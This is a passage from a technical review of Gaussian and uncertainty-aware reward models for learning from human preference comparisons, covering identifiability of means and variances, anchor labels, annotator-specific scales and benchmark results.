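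A single bell curve also has only one peak. Thurstone thought it safe to assume a normal distribution for a group unless it was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". That is a good description of people who disagree about limericks. Suppose half of them give a response a utility of 4 and the other half give it −2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, as for P. The table shows how the response would do against opponents whose utility is the same for everyone:

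| Opponent's utility | Actual share preferring the divisive response | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |

Raising the standard deviation to 30 would bring all three predictions within 3 percentage points of 50%. But the model would then predict that 38% of people prefer the response to one worth 10, though nobody does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this kind of population in a simulation. Each alternative was a number a between 0 and 1. Alternatives below 0.8 had utility a for everybody, while those from 0.8 upwards had utility 2a for half the population and 0 for the rest. Their distributional models correctly assigned high variance to the alternatives that divided people. A Gaussian can therefore show that people are divided, but it misrepresents how their utilities are distributed. For a = 0.9, the utilities are 1.8 and 0,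 and a bell curve with the right mean peaks at 0.9, a utility that nobody assigns. Categorical models, described in a later section, can have two peaks.

The remaining limit is that the model draws the two responses' rewards independently, although the same person judges both. Thurstone noted that somebody in a generous mood will think better of both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. He also described a contrast effect, where a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, which makes the correlation negative. He thought the correlation was small enough to ignore for complex objects such as handwriting. Ignoring it is harder to defend for a group of people with lasting tastes, because a person who likes one long answer will probably like another.

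Suppose people compare a long answer, a short answer and a misspelled copy of each. Nearly everyone prefers the clean version to its misspelled copy. Half the people prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, and they care more about length than spelling, so every long answer splits 50:50 with every short one. A Gaussian model with independent utilities can match these four splits only if all four means are equal. It must then also predict 50:50 between each clean answer and its misspelled copy. With only one short answer, the model could come close to all the votes by giving that answer a huge variance. With two, a huge variance would push the predicted vote between the short answers towards 50:50, even though people almost all agree on which is better. A model with correlated utilities could fit all the votes, because a person's taste for length would cancel out when they compared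 two long answers.

### Disagreement or too little data?

A reward model can be uncertain because people disagree or because it has too little data. If three of five annotators prefer response A, the estimated share of people who prefer it is 60%, with a standard error of 22 percentage points. If 3,000 of 5,000 prefer it, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, but people are still split 60:40. Statisticians call uncertainty from limited data epistemic, and uncertainty that remains with unlimited data aleatoric. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that the variance in their model is meant to capture hidden context and needn't disappear even with infinite data.

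However, the variance is itself an estimate, and it can be wrong on a prompt unlike anything in the training data. The network might predict a small variance because it has never learned that people disagree about the subject. Measuring uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data requires a different method.

Several recent "uncertainty-aware" reward models estimate how reliable their predictions are rather than how much people disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry model and adds upper and lower confidence bounds to each reward, to reflect training on a finite dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates how unreliable each predicted reward is, so that reinforcement learning can give unreliable ones less weight. High uncertainty in either model is a reason to check the prediction, but it doesn't establish that people are divided.

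Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Their model, URM, learns from ratings instead of comparisons and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. The sum of the variances measures aleatoric uncertainty. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they train three such models with different random starting points and take the largest difference between their rewards. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) also classes URM's variance as aleatoric and contrasts URM with Bayesian reward models, which express epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution over the network's weights.

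Whether URM's variance reflects disagreement depends on how developers train it. One of Lou and colleagues' two methods maximises the likelihood of the ratings, so the variance grows when ratings of similar responses differ. The other draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating R. Averaged over the random draws, that penalty is

(r − R)² + s²

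which is always lower when s is smaller. This second method therefore pushes the spread towards zero whether or not people disagree, although it produced the higher scores on RewardBench. The data matter too. Lou and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, originally offered only ratings combined across annotators. If Lou and colleagues used that version, even the first method had little direct evidence of how annotators differed.

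Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty are usually hard to tell apart, and they propose filtering out data when either is high. This is a reasonable way to avoid bad reward signals, but it would also remove many of the cases that matter most to a developer who wants to serve people with different tastes.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, combine both kinds in one number. Their model, PURM, also gives each response a normal distribution, but it averages the Bradley-Terry probability σ(U_A − U_B) over random draws instead of using Φ. They argue that a standard deviation means little without knowing how far apart the means are, so they measure uncertainty by how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of other responses:

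overlap = √(2s_A s_B / (s_A² + s_B²)) · exp(−(r_A − r_B)² / (4(s_A² + s_B²)))

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they move apart. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many others.

In one test, Sun, Cheng and colleagues reversed a growing fraction of the training labels. The model's uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as it learned the opposite preference. A Bradley-Terry model's margins should also shrink and then reverse as more labels are reversed. Randomly reversed labels are a poor substitute for people with different tastes, because they add the same noise to every comparison. In another test, uncertainty was higher on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text than on the chat data of RewardBench. Uncertainty therefore rises with both inconsistent labels and unfamiliar material, so a high value doesn't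 identify the cause.

The overlap can even be lowest for the response that divides people most. With the means and standard deviations fitted to the three answers above, C overlaps with B by 0.61 and with P by 0.57, and P overlaps with B by 0.55. Each answer's average overlap with the other two is therefore 0.59 for C, 0.58 for B and 0.56 for P. The polarising answer, P, gets the lowest uncertainty because its wide, flat distribution overlaps less with the two narrow ones than they do with each other.

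## Can the mean and the variance be learned from comparisons alone?

Comparisons can determine the normalised margins of a Gaussian reward model, but many sets of means and variances produce the same margins. Even unlimited comparisons would therefore not determine the means and variances uniquely, which statisticians describe by saying they are not identifiable. Identifying them requires extra assumptions or extra labels, and the source of those labels affects whether the fitted variance measures human disagreement.

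### Shifting and stretching the scale

Fang and colleagues begin with two changes that no comparison can detect. The first adds the same constant to every mean, which leaves every difference between means as it was. The second multiplies every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number c. The normalised margin becomes

(c·r_A − c·r_B) / √(c²s_A² + c²s_B²) = c(r_A − r_B) / (c·√(s_A² + s_B²)) = (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)

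so c cancels and every predicted vote stays the same. For example, the earlier fit to the competent, polarising and basic answers had means of 1, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 3 and 0.5. Means of 12, 12 and 10 with standard deviations of 1, 6 and 1 fit the votes equally well. A Bradley-Terry model has only the first freedom, because its noise has a fixed size.

The missing zero point and unit look easy to supply. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review of statistical work, lists the usual ways to fix the zero point, which are to set one object's value to zero or to make all the values sum to zero. Setting one standard deviation to 1 would fix the unit, and Zhang and colleagues' five-grade labels also fix it.

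The constant added to the means and the constant multiplying the means and standard deviations can both differ from prompt to prompt, as the added constant can in a Bradley-Terry model. A developer could double every mean and standard deviation for questions about poetry, but not for questions about tax, without changing the predicted votes. Fixing one mean and one standard deviation therefore sets the zero point and unit for only one prompt, not for a whole dataset. Variances learned from comparisons within prompts can show that a limerick divides people more than a formal paragraph about the same subject, but not that poetry divides people more than tax. A network will still give variances for both topics because it uses the same weights for every prompt, but their common unit comes from the network's architecture and training, not from the votes.

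Fang and colleagues trained a Gaussian model on HelpSteer2 and found that its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated across responses, which they take as a sign that the model had failed to separate quality from disagreement. The global shift and stretch can't explain this correlation either, because a correlation doesn't change when every mean moves by the same amount or when both quantities are multiplied by the same positive number. If the correlation is a fault, fixing one mean and one standard deviation would not remove it.

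### Too few win rates

As the previous section explained, n responses to a prompt have 2n − 2 unknowns once the zero and the unit are fixed. The votes provide n(n − 1)/2 win rates, which is too few for two or three responses. With four responses, there are six unknowns and six win rates, so no win rate is left over to test the fit.

The three answers show what a missing win rate means in practice. Set B's mean to 0 and C's to 1, which uses up the two free choices. The tie between C and P then puts P's mean at 1 too. The other two votes fix only the sums s_B² + s_C² = 0.5 and s_B² + s_P² = 9.25, so all of these fits predict the same votes:

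| Fit | Standard deviation of B | Standard deviation of C | Standard deviation of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.04 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.96 |

The votes show that P is by far the most divisive answer, but not whether C is seven times as divisive as B or the reverse.

Having more responses doesn't always help. Variance has no effect on votes when the means are equal, so even forty such responses would reveal nothing about it, and its effect is weak when the means are close. Suppose a developer already knows that A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's and that B's standard deviation is 1, and only wants to know whether A's is 1 or 2. The model predicts that 64% of people will prefer A if it is 1 and 59% if it is 2. Separating those predictions by two standard errors would take nearly 400 votes on that pair, and real datasets have only a handful per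 pair.

Many datasets have only one pair per prompt, so the network has to learn variances by generalising across prompts. If, over thousands of prompts, limericks beat weak answers less reliably than formal paragraphs do, the network can infer that limericks have a high variance. This may work well for broad, recurring features such as length or format. But it assumes that limericks about photosynthesis divide people about as much as limericks about grief, which can't be checked using the votes on either prompt.

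### What richer comparisons can add

The count above assumes that people's utilities for different responses are independent, which is doubtful for lasting tastes. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) allows any correlation between utilities. It proves that with three or more responses, even after fixing the zero and the unit of the utility scale, there are always infinitely many combinations of means, variances and correlations that predict the same pairwise votes.

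In a Gaussian model with free correlations, n responses leave n(n − 1)/2 + n − 2 unknowns, n − 2 more than the number of win rates. Eight responses, for example, have 34 unknowns and 28 win rates. So comparisons alone plausibly cannot determine the means and variances. Each win rate depends on the difference between two means and the spread of that difference. Free correlations allow a different spread for every pair, so changes in the spreads can often offset a small change in the means.

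Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that asking people for the best of three responses solves the problem. Together with pairwise votes, these choices determine what share of people hold each full ranking. Everyone who prefers C to B either puts C first or ranks the three P, C, B. In the example, 92% prefer C to B and 42% put C first, so the other 50% must rank them P, C, B. Three responses have six possible rankings and therefore five independent shares, enough for the four unknowns.

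Even full rankings don't determine how much opinions of a single response vary, however. Cattelan gives an example with three objects:

| | Variance of 1 | Variance of 2 | Variance of 3 | Covariance of 1 and 2 | Covariance of 1 and 3 | Covariance of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second population | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 |

In both populations, the difference between any two objects has a variance of 2, and the differences are correlated in the same way. If the means match too, each ranking is as common in one population as in the other. Yet opinions of all three objects vary equally in the first population, while in the second they vary twice as much for object 2 as for object 1. Adding the same amount to all of a person's utilities doesn't change their comparisons, so comparisons can't distinguish the two populations.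 Cherapanamjeri and colleagues get a unique answer by measuring each utility relative to the person's average over the set of responses, so adding a response to the set can change the variance of the others. A Gaussian reward model with independent utilities also has a unique answer, because its covariances are fixed at zero.

Asking the same person to repeat a comparison helps with a different problem, namely that the fitted mean may not be the average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, suppose that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1 and a known consistency β. They make no assumption about how utilities vary between people. If a person picks A in W out of d repeats, one of their estimates of that person's utility difference is

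(H_W − H_(d−W)) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0

Take β = 2 and somebody for whom A is worth 1 more than B, the largest difference possible. That person picks A 88% of the time. The average estimate depends on the number of repeats:

| Repeats | Average estimate (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.94 |

The error shrinks exponentially with more repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed to rank options correctly grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility, and that no method can do better in general. A more obvious method, which caps each person's estimated difference at 1 and then averages, needs a number that grows with 1/Δ², because the cap removes overestimates and keeps underestimates. Another of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on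 average.

In this model the unit comes from people's own inconsistency, which Aiyer and Shao assume is the same for everyone. Current data also fall far short of what the method needs. Aiyer and Shao cite a Chatbot Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which is fewer than three votes per user, usually on different prompts.

### Two anchor labels

Cattelan points out that two people can give identical comparisons even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. To tell these people apart, we have to ask about one option at a time. Fang and colleagues do this with anchor labels, which mark whether a response's utility is above a fixed threshold. They use two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, which divide responses into roughly bad, normal and good.

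If a response's utility U has mean r and standard deviation s, the probability that it reaches threshold k is

q_k = Φ((r − τ_k)/s)

Let z_k be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to q_k, so that Φ(z_k) = q_k. Then r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. These are two equations with two unknowns, and subtracting one from the other gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.50. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the standard deviation is s = 2/(1 − 0) = 2 and the mean is r = −1 + 2 × 1 = 1. One threshold would not be enough, because a probability of 0.84 at −1 also fits a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

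The solution applies to each response separately, so it works across prompts and doesn't require responses to be independent. In principle, the anchor labels alone determine the mean and variance functions, and comparisons only add more data about them.

The network never sees the probabilities, only labels for individual responses. Fang and colleagues therefore train it with a combined loss,

L = L_pref + λ · L_anc

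where L_pref is the soft-label loss on the comparisons and λ sets the weight of the anchor labels. L_anc is the cross-entropy over the three classes. The response in the example falls below both thresholds with probability 0.16, between them with probability 0.34 and above both with probability 0.50. A label of "above both" then costs −ln 0.50 = 0.69, and a label of "below both" costs 1.84.

If the two thresholds are very close, the labels nearly always agree and the second adds little. If the thresholds are extreme, nearly every response gets the same label. A small standard deviation causes the same problem. With a mean of 1, a response exceeds −1 with probability 0.99997 if the standard deviation is 0.5 and 0.9999997 if it is 0.4, and no realistic number of labels could distinguish the two. Fang and colleagues' theory avoids this by assuming bounded means and standard deviations, which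 keeps the probability of every class above some minimum.

Under that assumption and some others, they prove that the estimated mean and standard deviation approach the true functions as both datasets grow. The smaller dataset limits the rate of convergence, so even a million comparisons can't make up for a shortage of anchor labels. The rate is standard for estimating a smooth function without knowing its formula, but it is slow when the function has many inputs. The error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the size of the smaller dataset, α measures smoothness and d is the number of features. With α = 2 and the 4,096 features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a million times more data would reduce the bound by less than 1%. Developers can't use the theorem to work out how many labels they need.

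### Recovering known variances in a simulation

On real data nobody knows the true variance, so Fang and colleagues first tested the method on artificial responses. Each prompt and each response was a list of ten random numbers, which fixed formulas turned into a true mean and a true standard deviation between 0.01 and 3. Artificial annotators then voted on each pair (the paper says five annotators in one place and ten in another). The anchor labels came from one random draw of each response's utility. Fang and colleagues trained small neural networks on 10,000 examples and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

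The model with anchors recovered means and standard deviations better than a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone. It also predicted votes more accurately, and its results improved as the share of responses with anchor labels rose from 10% to 100%.

Fang and colleagues measured recovery by the correlation between fitted and true values. A global shift or stretch doesn't change that correlation, so it can't explain why the model without anchors recovered the values poorly. A likely cause is that the values for each prompt can be stretched separately. One of the three terms in the formula for the true standard deviation depends only on the prompt, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine a factor that they all share.

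In a second test, they corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels by moving a response to one of the other two classes at random. Recovery got gradually worse but stayed ahead of the model without anchors. This robustness is partly a result of the measure. With 40% corruption, the class probabilities in the worked example change from 0.16, 0.34 and 0.50 to 0.26, 0.34 and 0.40. Solving the equations with these gives a standard deviation of 2.26 instead of 2. For a response with the same mean and a true standard deviation of 0.5, they give 1.83. The order survives, so the correlation can stay high, but a response with a quarter of the spread now appears to have four fifths of it. (These figures use the anchors alone. The comparisons would correct some of the error.)

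Random corruption is also the mildest kind. If a judge always marks limericks down, the network will learn that bias as if it were correct.

### What do the anchors measure on real data?

In the simulation, anchor labels come from the same distribution of utilities as the votes. Existing preference datasets rarely include labels for whether a response is good, so Fang and colleagues had AI models make them for the experiments on real data. One version uses scores from Skywork's 3-billion-parameter reward model. Two others use the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which grade each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Instruction following and factual correctness count for 25% each, completeness for 20%, and clarity, conciseness and safety for 10% each. The thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

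Each version relies on a single judge that scores each response once. Skywork's model always gives the same score to the same text, and Fang and colleagues set the DeepSeek judges' temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness. Each response is therefore either above a threshold or below it, so the true class probabilities are 0 or 1, which the theory rules out. There is also no population of people whose opinions could vary.

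A network trained on these labels still learns standard deviations above zero, because it can't predict the judge's scores perfectly. The standard deviations then partly reflect how hard those scores are to predict from the text. The scores can be hard to predict where people agree and easy to predict where they disagree.

Suppose the judge gives every limerick a middling score, although half of all people love limericks and half can't stand them. With thresholds of −1 and 1 and a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 3 gives the middle class a probability of 0.26 and a loss of 1.34 per label. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.05. The anchor loss is therefore lower with a small variance, even for responses that divide people. Now suppose the judge scores long calculations high if they are right and low if they are wrong, and the network can't do the arithmetic. Similar texts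 then land in the top and bottom classes, so the network learns a large variance, even though people who checked the calculations would agree.

Fang and colleagues give the anchor loss a small weight, λ = 0.1, but that offers limited protection. The comparison loss counteracts the anchor loss only when a change in the means and variances alters the normalised margins. Developers need anchors when different means and variances predict the same votes, but in those cases the comparison loss is flat, so even a lightly weighted anchor loss determines which values the model learns.

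The evidence from real data doesn't settle what the variance measures. Adding anchors weakened the correlation between means and standard deviations, which Fang and colleagues interpret as separating quality from disagreement. But an unpredictable judge could weaken it too, and nobody knows what the correlation should be. Fang and colleagues don't report whether annotators disagreed more often about responses with a large fitted standard deviation. The anchored models did better on benchmarks, but a network can also learn from a strong judge's labels which responses are good, and that would improve its results whatever the variance measured.

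An experiment with networks of different sizes could separate the two readings. If the standard deviation measures how unpredictable the judge is, it should fall when a larger network learns to predict the judge better. A network that explains 75% of the variance in the judge's scores leaves a residual standard deviation of half the original, and one that explains 96% leaves a fifth. If the standard deviation instead measures human disagreement about a response, it should not fall, because that disagreement doesn't depend on the size of the network.

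Having several people label each response would be better still, because q₁ and q₂ would then be shares of people. Fang and colleagues mention human annotators as a possible source of labels. PersonalLLM would allow a trial run without new labels, because ten reward models have already scored every response in it. After putting their scores on a common scale, a developer could count how many of each response's ten scores exceed each threshold. The resulting variance would at least describe disagreement among the ten reward models, which act as the annotators whose votes the model is trained to predict.

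Human labels would also reflect how strict each person is. Cattelan describes studies in which people used only some of the categories on a scale, and models that give each person different thresholds. Suppose opinions of a response have a standard deviation of 2 and strictness varies between raters with a standard deviation of 1.5. An estimate from the labels that ignored strictness would give √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. Strictness cancels out when one person compares two responses, so the anchor labels and the votes would imply different variances. With only one label per person, lasting differences between people also couldn't be told apart from passing moods. To separate them, Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting ordinary votes by default and repeats for a smaller subset.

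### Attaching the scale to the annotator

A Gaussian reward model explains an uneven vote by the spread of opinion about each response. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, explain it by the person who votes. Every response has one reward r, shared by everybody, and each annotator has a scale k that depends on traits such as age and education:

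P(A preferred to B) = σ(k · (r_A − r_B))

When A's reward is 1 higher than B's, an annotator with a scale of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and one with a scale of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. An annotator with a scale of 0 is equally likely to pick either response, and one with a negative scale tends to pick the response with the lower reward. Liu and colleagues call the scale "rationality".

This model has a stretching problem too, because doubling every scale and halving every reward changes no prediction. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues write the scale as a known term plus a weighted sum of traits,

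k = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x)

where x describes the annotator, ψ₀ and ψ are known functions and γ holds the weights to be learned. Their condition for identification is that ψ₀ isn't zero everywhere. In practice they take one trait and fix its weight at 1, which sets the unit. The fixed term must also be impossible to reproduce from the other traits. Otherwise, changes in their weights could undo the fix.

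They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants come from 75 countries. Some of the estimated weights, relative to a baseline group for each trait, were:

| Trait | Weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
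| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

Liu and colleagues interpret a higher scale as more reliable judgement. But since the model assumes everyone shares one reward, a group also gets a higher scale if its tastes happen to match those of the whole sample. A group that splits evenly between two firm and opposite tastes gets a scale near 0, as if its members chose at random. People aged 55 to 64 may be more careful than the baseline group, or they may agree with one another more about what makes a good answer. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the theory treats all comparisons as independent even though each participant supplied about 28 on average.

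The annotator's scale can't replace a variance for each response. If every scale is positive, C and P can tie only if they have the same reward, and then each group must prefer C to B as often as it prefers P to B. The actual shares were 92% and 63%. The scale is easier to estimate than the variances, since a few dozen traits each appear in thousands of comparisons, but it requires a record of who gave each label, which Fang and colleagues' method doesn't.

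## Do Gaussian reward models work better in experiments?

In experiments so far, Gaussian reward models have been somewhat better than single-score models at finding the pairs that divide annotators, but not reliably better at predicting which response people prefer. Gaussian models with anchor labels score much higher on some benchmarks, but those labels come from strong AI judges, and a single-score model might improve just as much with the same labels.

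### Finding the pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on MultiPref or HelpSteer2 and tested each on 500 new pairs from the same dataset. They measured accuracy and, with AUROC, how well each model identified the pairs people disagree on. For single-score models, they treated a small difference between the two scores as a sign of disagreement. For Gaussian models, they looked for a small gap between the means together with large standard deviations.

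| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every annotation | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Gaussian, winners only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
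| Gaussian, five-grade labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |

(Skywork and Nemotron had already trained on parts of HelpSteer2, so their results cover only MultiPref.)

Every single-score model has an AUROC below 0.5 for detecting disagreement. The Gaussian model with five-grade labels does better on both datasets and is as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models. With 500 test pairs, the standard error of an AUROC is roughly 0.03. The Gaussian model's lead of 0.16 over the better Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref is too large to be chance. Its lead of 0.09 on HelpSteer2 is less certain because it is only about twice the standard error of the difference.

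An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest. Suppose people are divided on 39% of pairs, as in MultiPref, and the model's disagreement scores for divided and undivided pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 20% of the undivided pairs for special treatment would then flag about 33% of the divided ones, and only 52% of all flagged pairs would be divided.

Even a perfect model couldn't reach 1, though, because four votes don't reliably show whether a population is divided. For example, if half of all pairs split the population 50:50, the rest split it 90:10, and a pair counts as divided when any of its four annotators dissents, a model that predicted every population split exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.78. On that scale, 0.615 is about 40% of the way from guessing (0.5) to a perfect model (0.78).

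But the comparison isn't quite even, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the weight on the standard deviations using 500 labelled pairs, whereas the single-score models had nothing to tune. Nemotron's AUROC of 0.400 means that its margins tend to be larger on divided pairs. Anyone who noticed this on the tuning pairs could treat a large margin as the sign of disagreement instead and score 0.600, nearly as high as the Gaussian model.

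Ties may explain this odd result. Nemotron's average margin was 7.33 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, but only 3.48 on pairs that most of them called a tie. If the test counts those ties as agreement, a rule that treats small margins as a sign of disagreement will wrongly flag them first. Part of the Gaussian model's advantage on MultiPref may then come from recognising ties, which were in its training data. On HelpSteer2, reversing the rule would give the single-score models only about 0.52, so the Gaussian model would still lead by 0.06.

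The models also learned from different labels. The Bradley-Terry models had no information about the strength of each preference, which the five-grade labels include. The Gaussian model trained only on winners allows a fairer comparison. Its AUROC is 0.11 higher on MultiPref and 0.08 higher on HelpSteer2 than that of the Bradley-Terry model trained on every annotation, which suggests that the variance itself helps with detection. But the same model's accuracy on MultiPref is 0.533, barely better than chance, so it would make a poor reward model.

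Training on winners alone probably doesn't inherently cause such low accuracy. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced this loss, and their own Gaussian model predicted people's choices as well as a Bradley-Terry model did (68.4% against 68.2%). Fang and colleagues trained Gaussian models with a soft-label version of the loss and didn't see a general collapse either. Both groups used a softplus function to keep the spread positive, whereas Zhang and colleagues took the absolute value of the network's output and added 0.1. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the normal curve with a logistic one. One of these details may have disrupted training, in which case the table overstates how much five-grade labels add to accuracy.

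The difference in length between two responses might also identify divided pairs well, without a reward model, because verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues compare reward models only with one another, so we don't know how close word counts would come to the 0.615.

### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

In real datasets, the cause of a split vote is open to interpretation. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier created disagreement with a known cause by training on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. At first the mixture caused little conflict, because the two kinds of label came with different prompts, from which a network could infer the criterion. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed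 with them on 63% of comparisons.

They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on helpfulness labels, on harmlessness labels, and on the mixture. To measure how much of the variation in utility depends on the hidden criterion, they calculated

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

where μ and σ² are a response's fitted mean and variance. A value near 1 means that the fitted variances are small compared with the differences between responses.

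| Training labels | r² | Average variance as a share of Var(μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 12% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 30% |
| Both | 0.53 | 89% |

The variance clearly rose when the labels mixed two criteria, as it should. The exact values of r² are less informative because they depend on Var(μ), which depends on how means compare across prompts, and comparisons within a prompt don't determine that. The single-criterion models also went through their data twice, while the mixed model went through its larger dataset once, to keep the number of training steps similar. A second pass can let a network fit individual labels more closely, which would shrink the fitted variances and raise r² even if the amount of disagreement were the same.

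Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested whether the variance could make a reward model safer. They used 187 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, each with a safe response and a harmful one, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model and training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
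|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, both, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, both, scored by a low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |

The low quantile is the 1st percentile of a response's distribution, which for a Gaussian is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a harmful response has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, because it scores high on one criterion and low on the other, while a safe response has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The harmful response has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is about −1.5, compared with about −0.2 for the safe one.

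The Gaussian model is no safer than the standard one when it scores responses by their means: it makes harmful choices in 57 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. Scoring by the low quantile reduces the Gaussian model's harmful choices to 38, nine fewer than the standard model. That is a difference of 4.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance because each rate has a standard error of about 3 points.

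Using the quantile also lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 points. A developer could make a similar trade-off with a standard model by giving harmlessness labels more weight, or could train separate models for the two criteria and combine their scores. But both approaches require a record of which criterion produced each label, and Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their method for data without that record. They tested only the reward models' choices between existing responses and didn't train a language model against those reward models.

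### Accuracy on reward benchmarks

If a Gaussian model represents preferences better, we might expect it to predict them better too. Fang and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, and models with 8 billion parameters on only the first two. They mainly compare a Bradley-Terry model with soft labels, a plain Gaussian model, and three Gaussian models with anchors, one for each AI judge.

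The table gives a selection of their accuracies on RewardBench:

| Training data | Parameters | Bradley-Terry | Plain Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref | 3 billion | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
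| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

The plain Gaussian model beats Bradley-Terry in four of these eight comparisons and loses the other four. Three of its wins are on MultiPref, and in one of those both models score below 50%, which is worse than guessing. A Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels also beats the plain Gaussian on MultiPref, scoring 58.6% with 1 billion parameters and 75.9% with 3 billion.

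In this selection, the plain Gaussian beats both kinds of Bradley-Terry model only at 8 billion parameters, where it does so on both datasets. A larger network may be better at learning to tell from a response's text whether people will disagree about it. But two comparisons are too few to establish a trend, and the accuracies have no error bars, so it is unclear how much they would change if the training were repeated.

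Fang and colleagues describe the plain Gaussian and Bradley-Terry models as comparable. They report that Evan Frick reached a similar result in a 2025 thesis at the University of California, Berkeley. They take this as support for their argument that a variance needs extra labels to be useful.

Frick also helped create the other benchmark they use, PPE-P. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, describes 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, with responses from 20 language models in more than 121 languages. Chatbot Arena users ask their own questions and vote for the answer they prefer, so taste matters more than on RewardBench. Representing disagreement should therefore be more likely to improve a model's results there.

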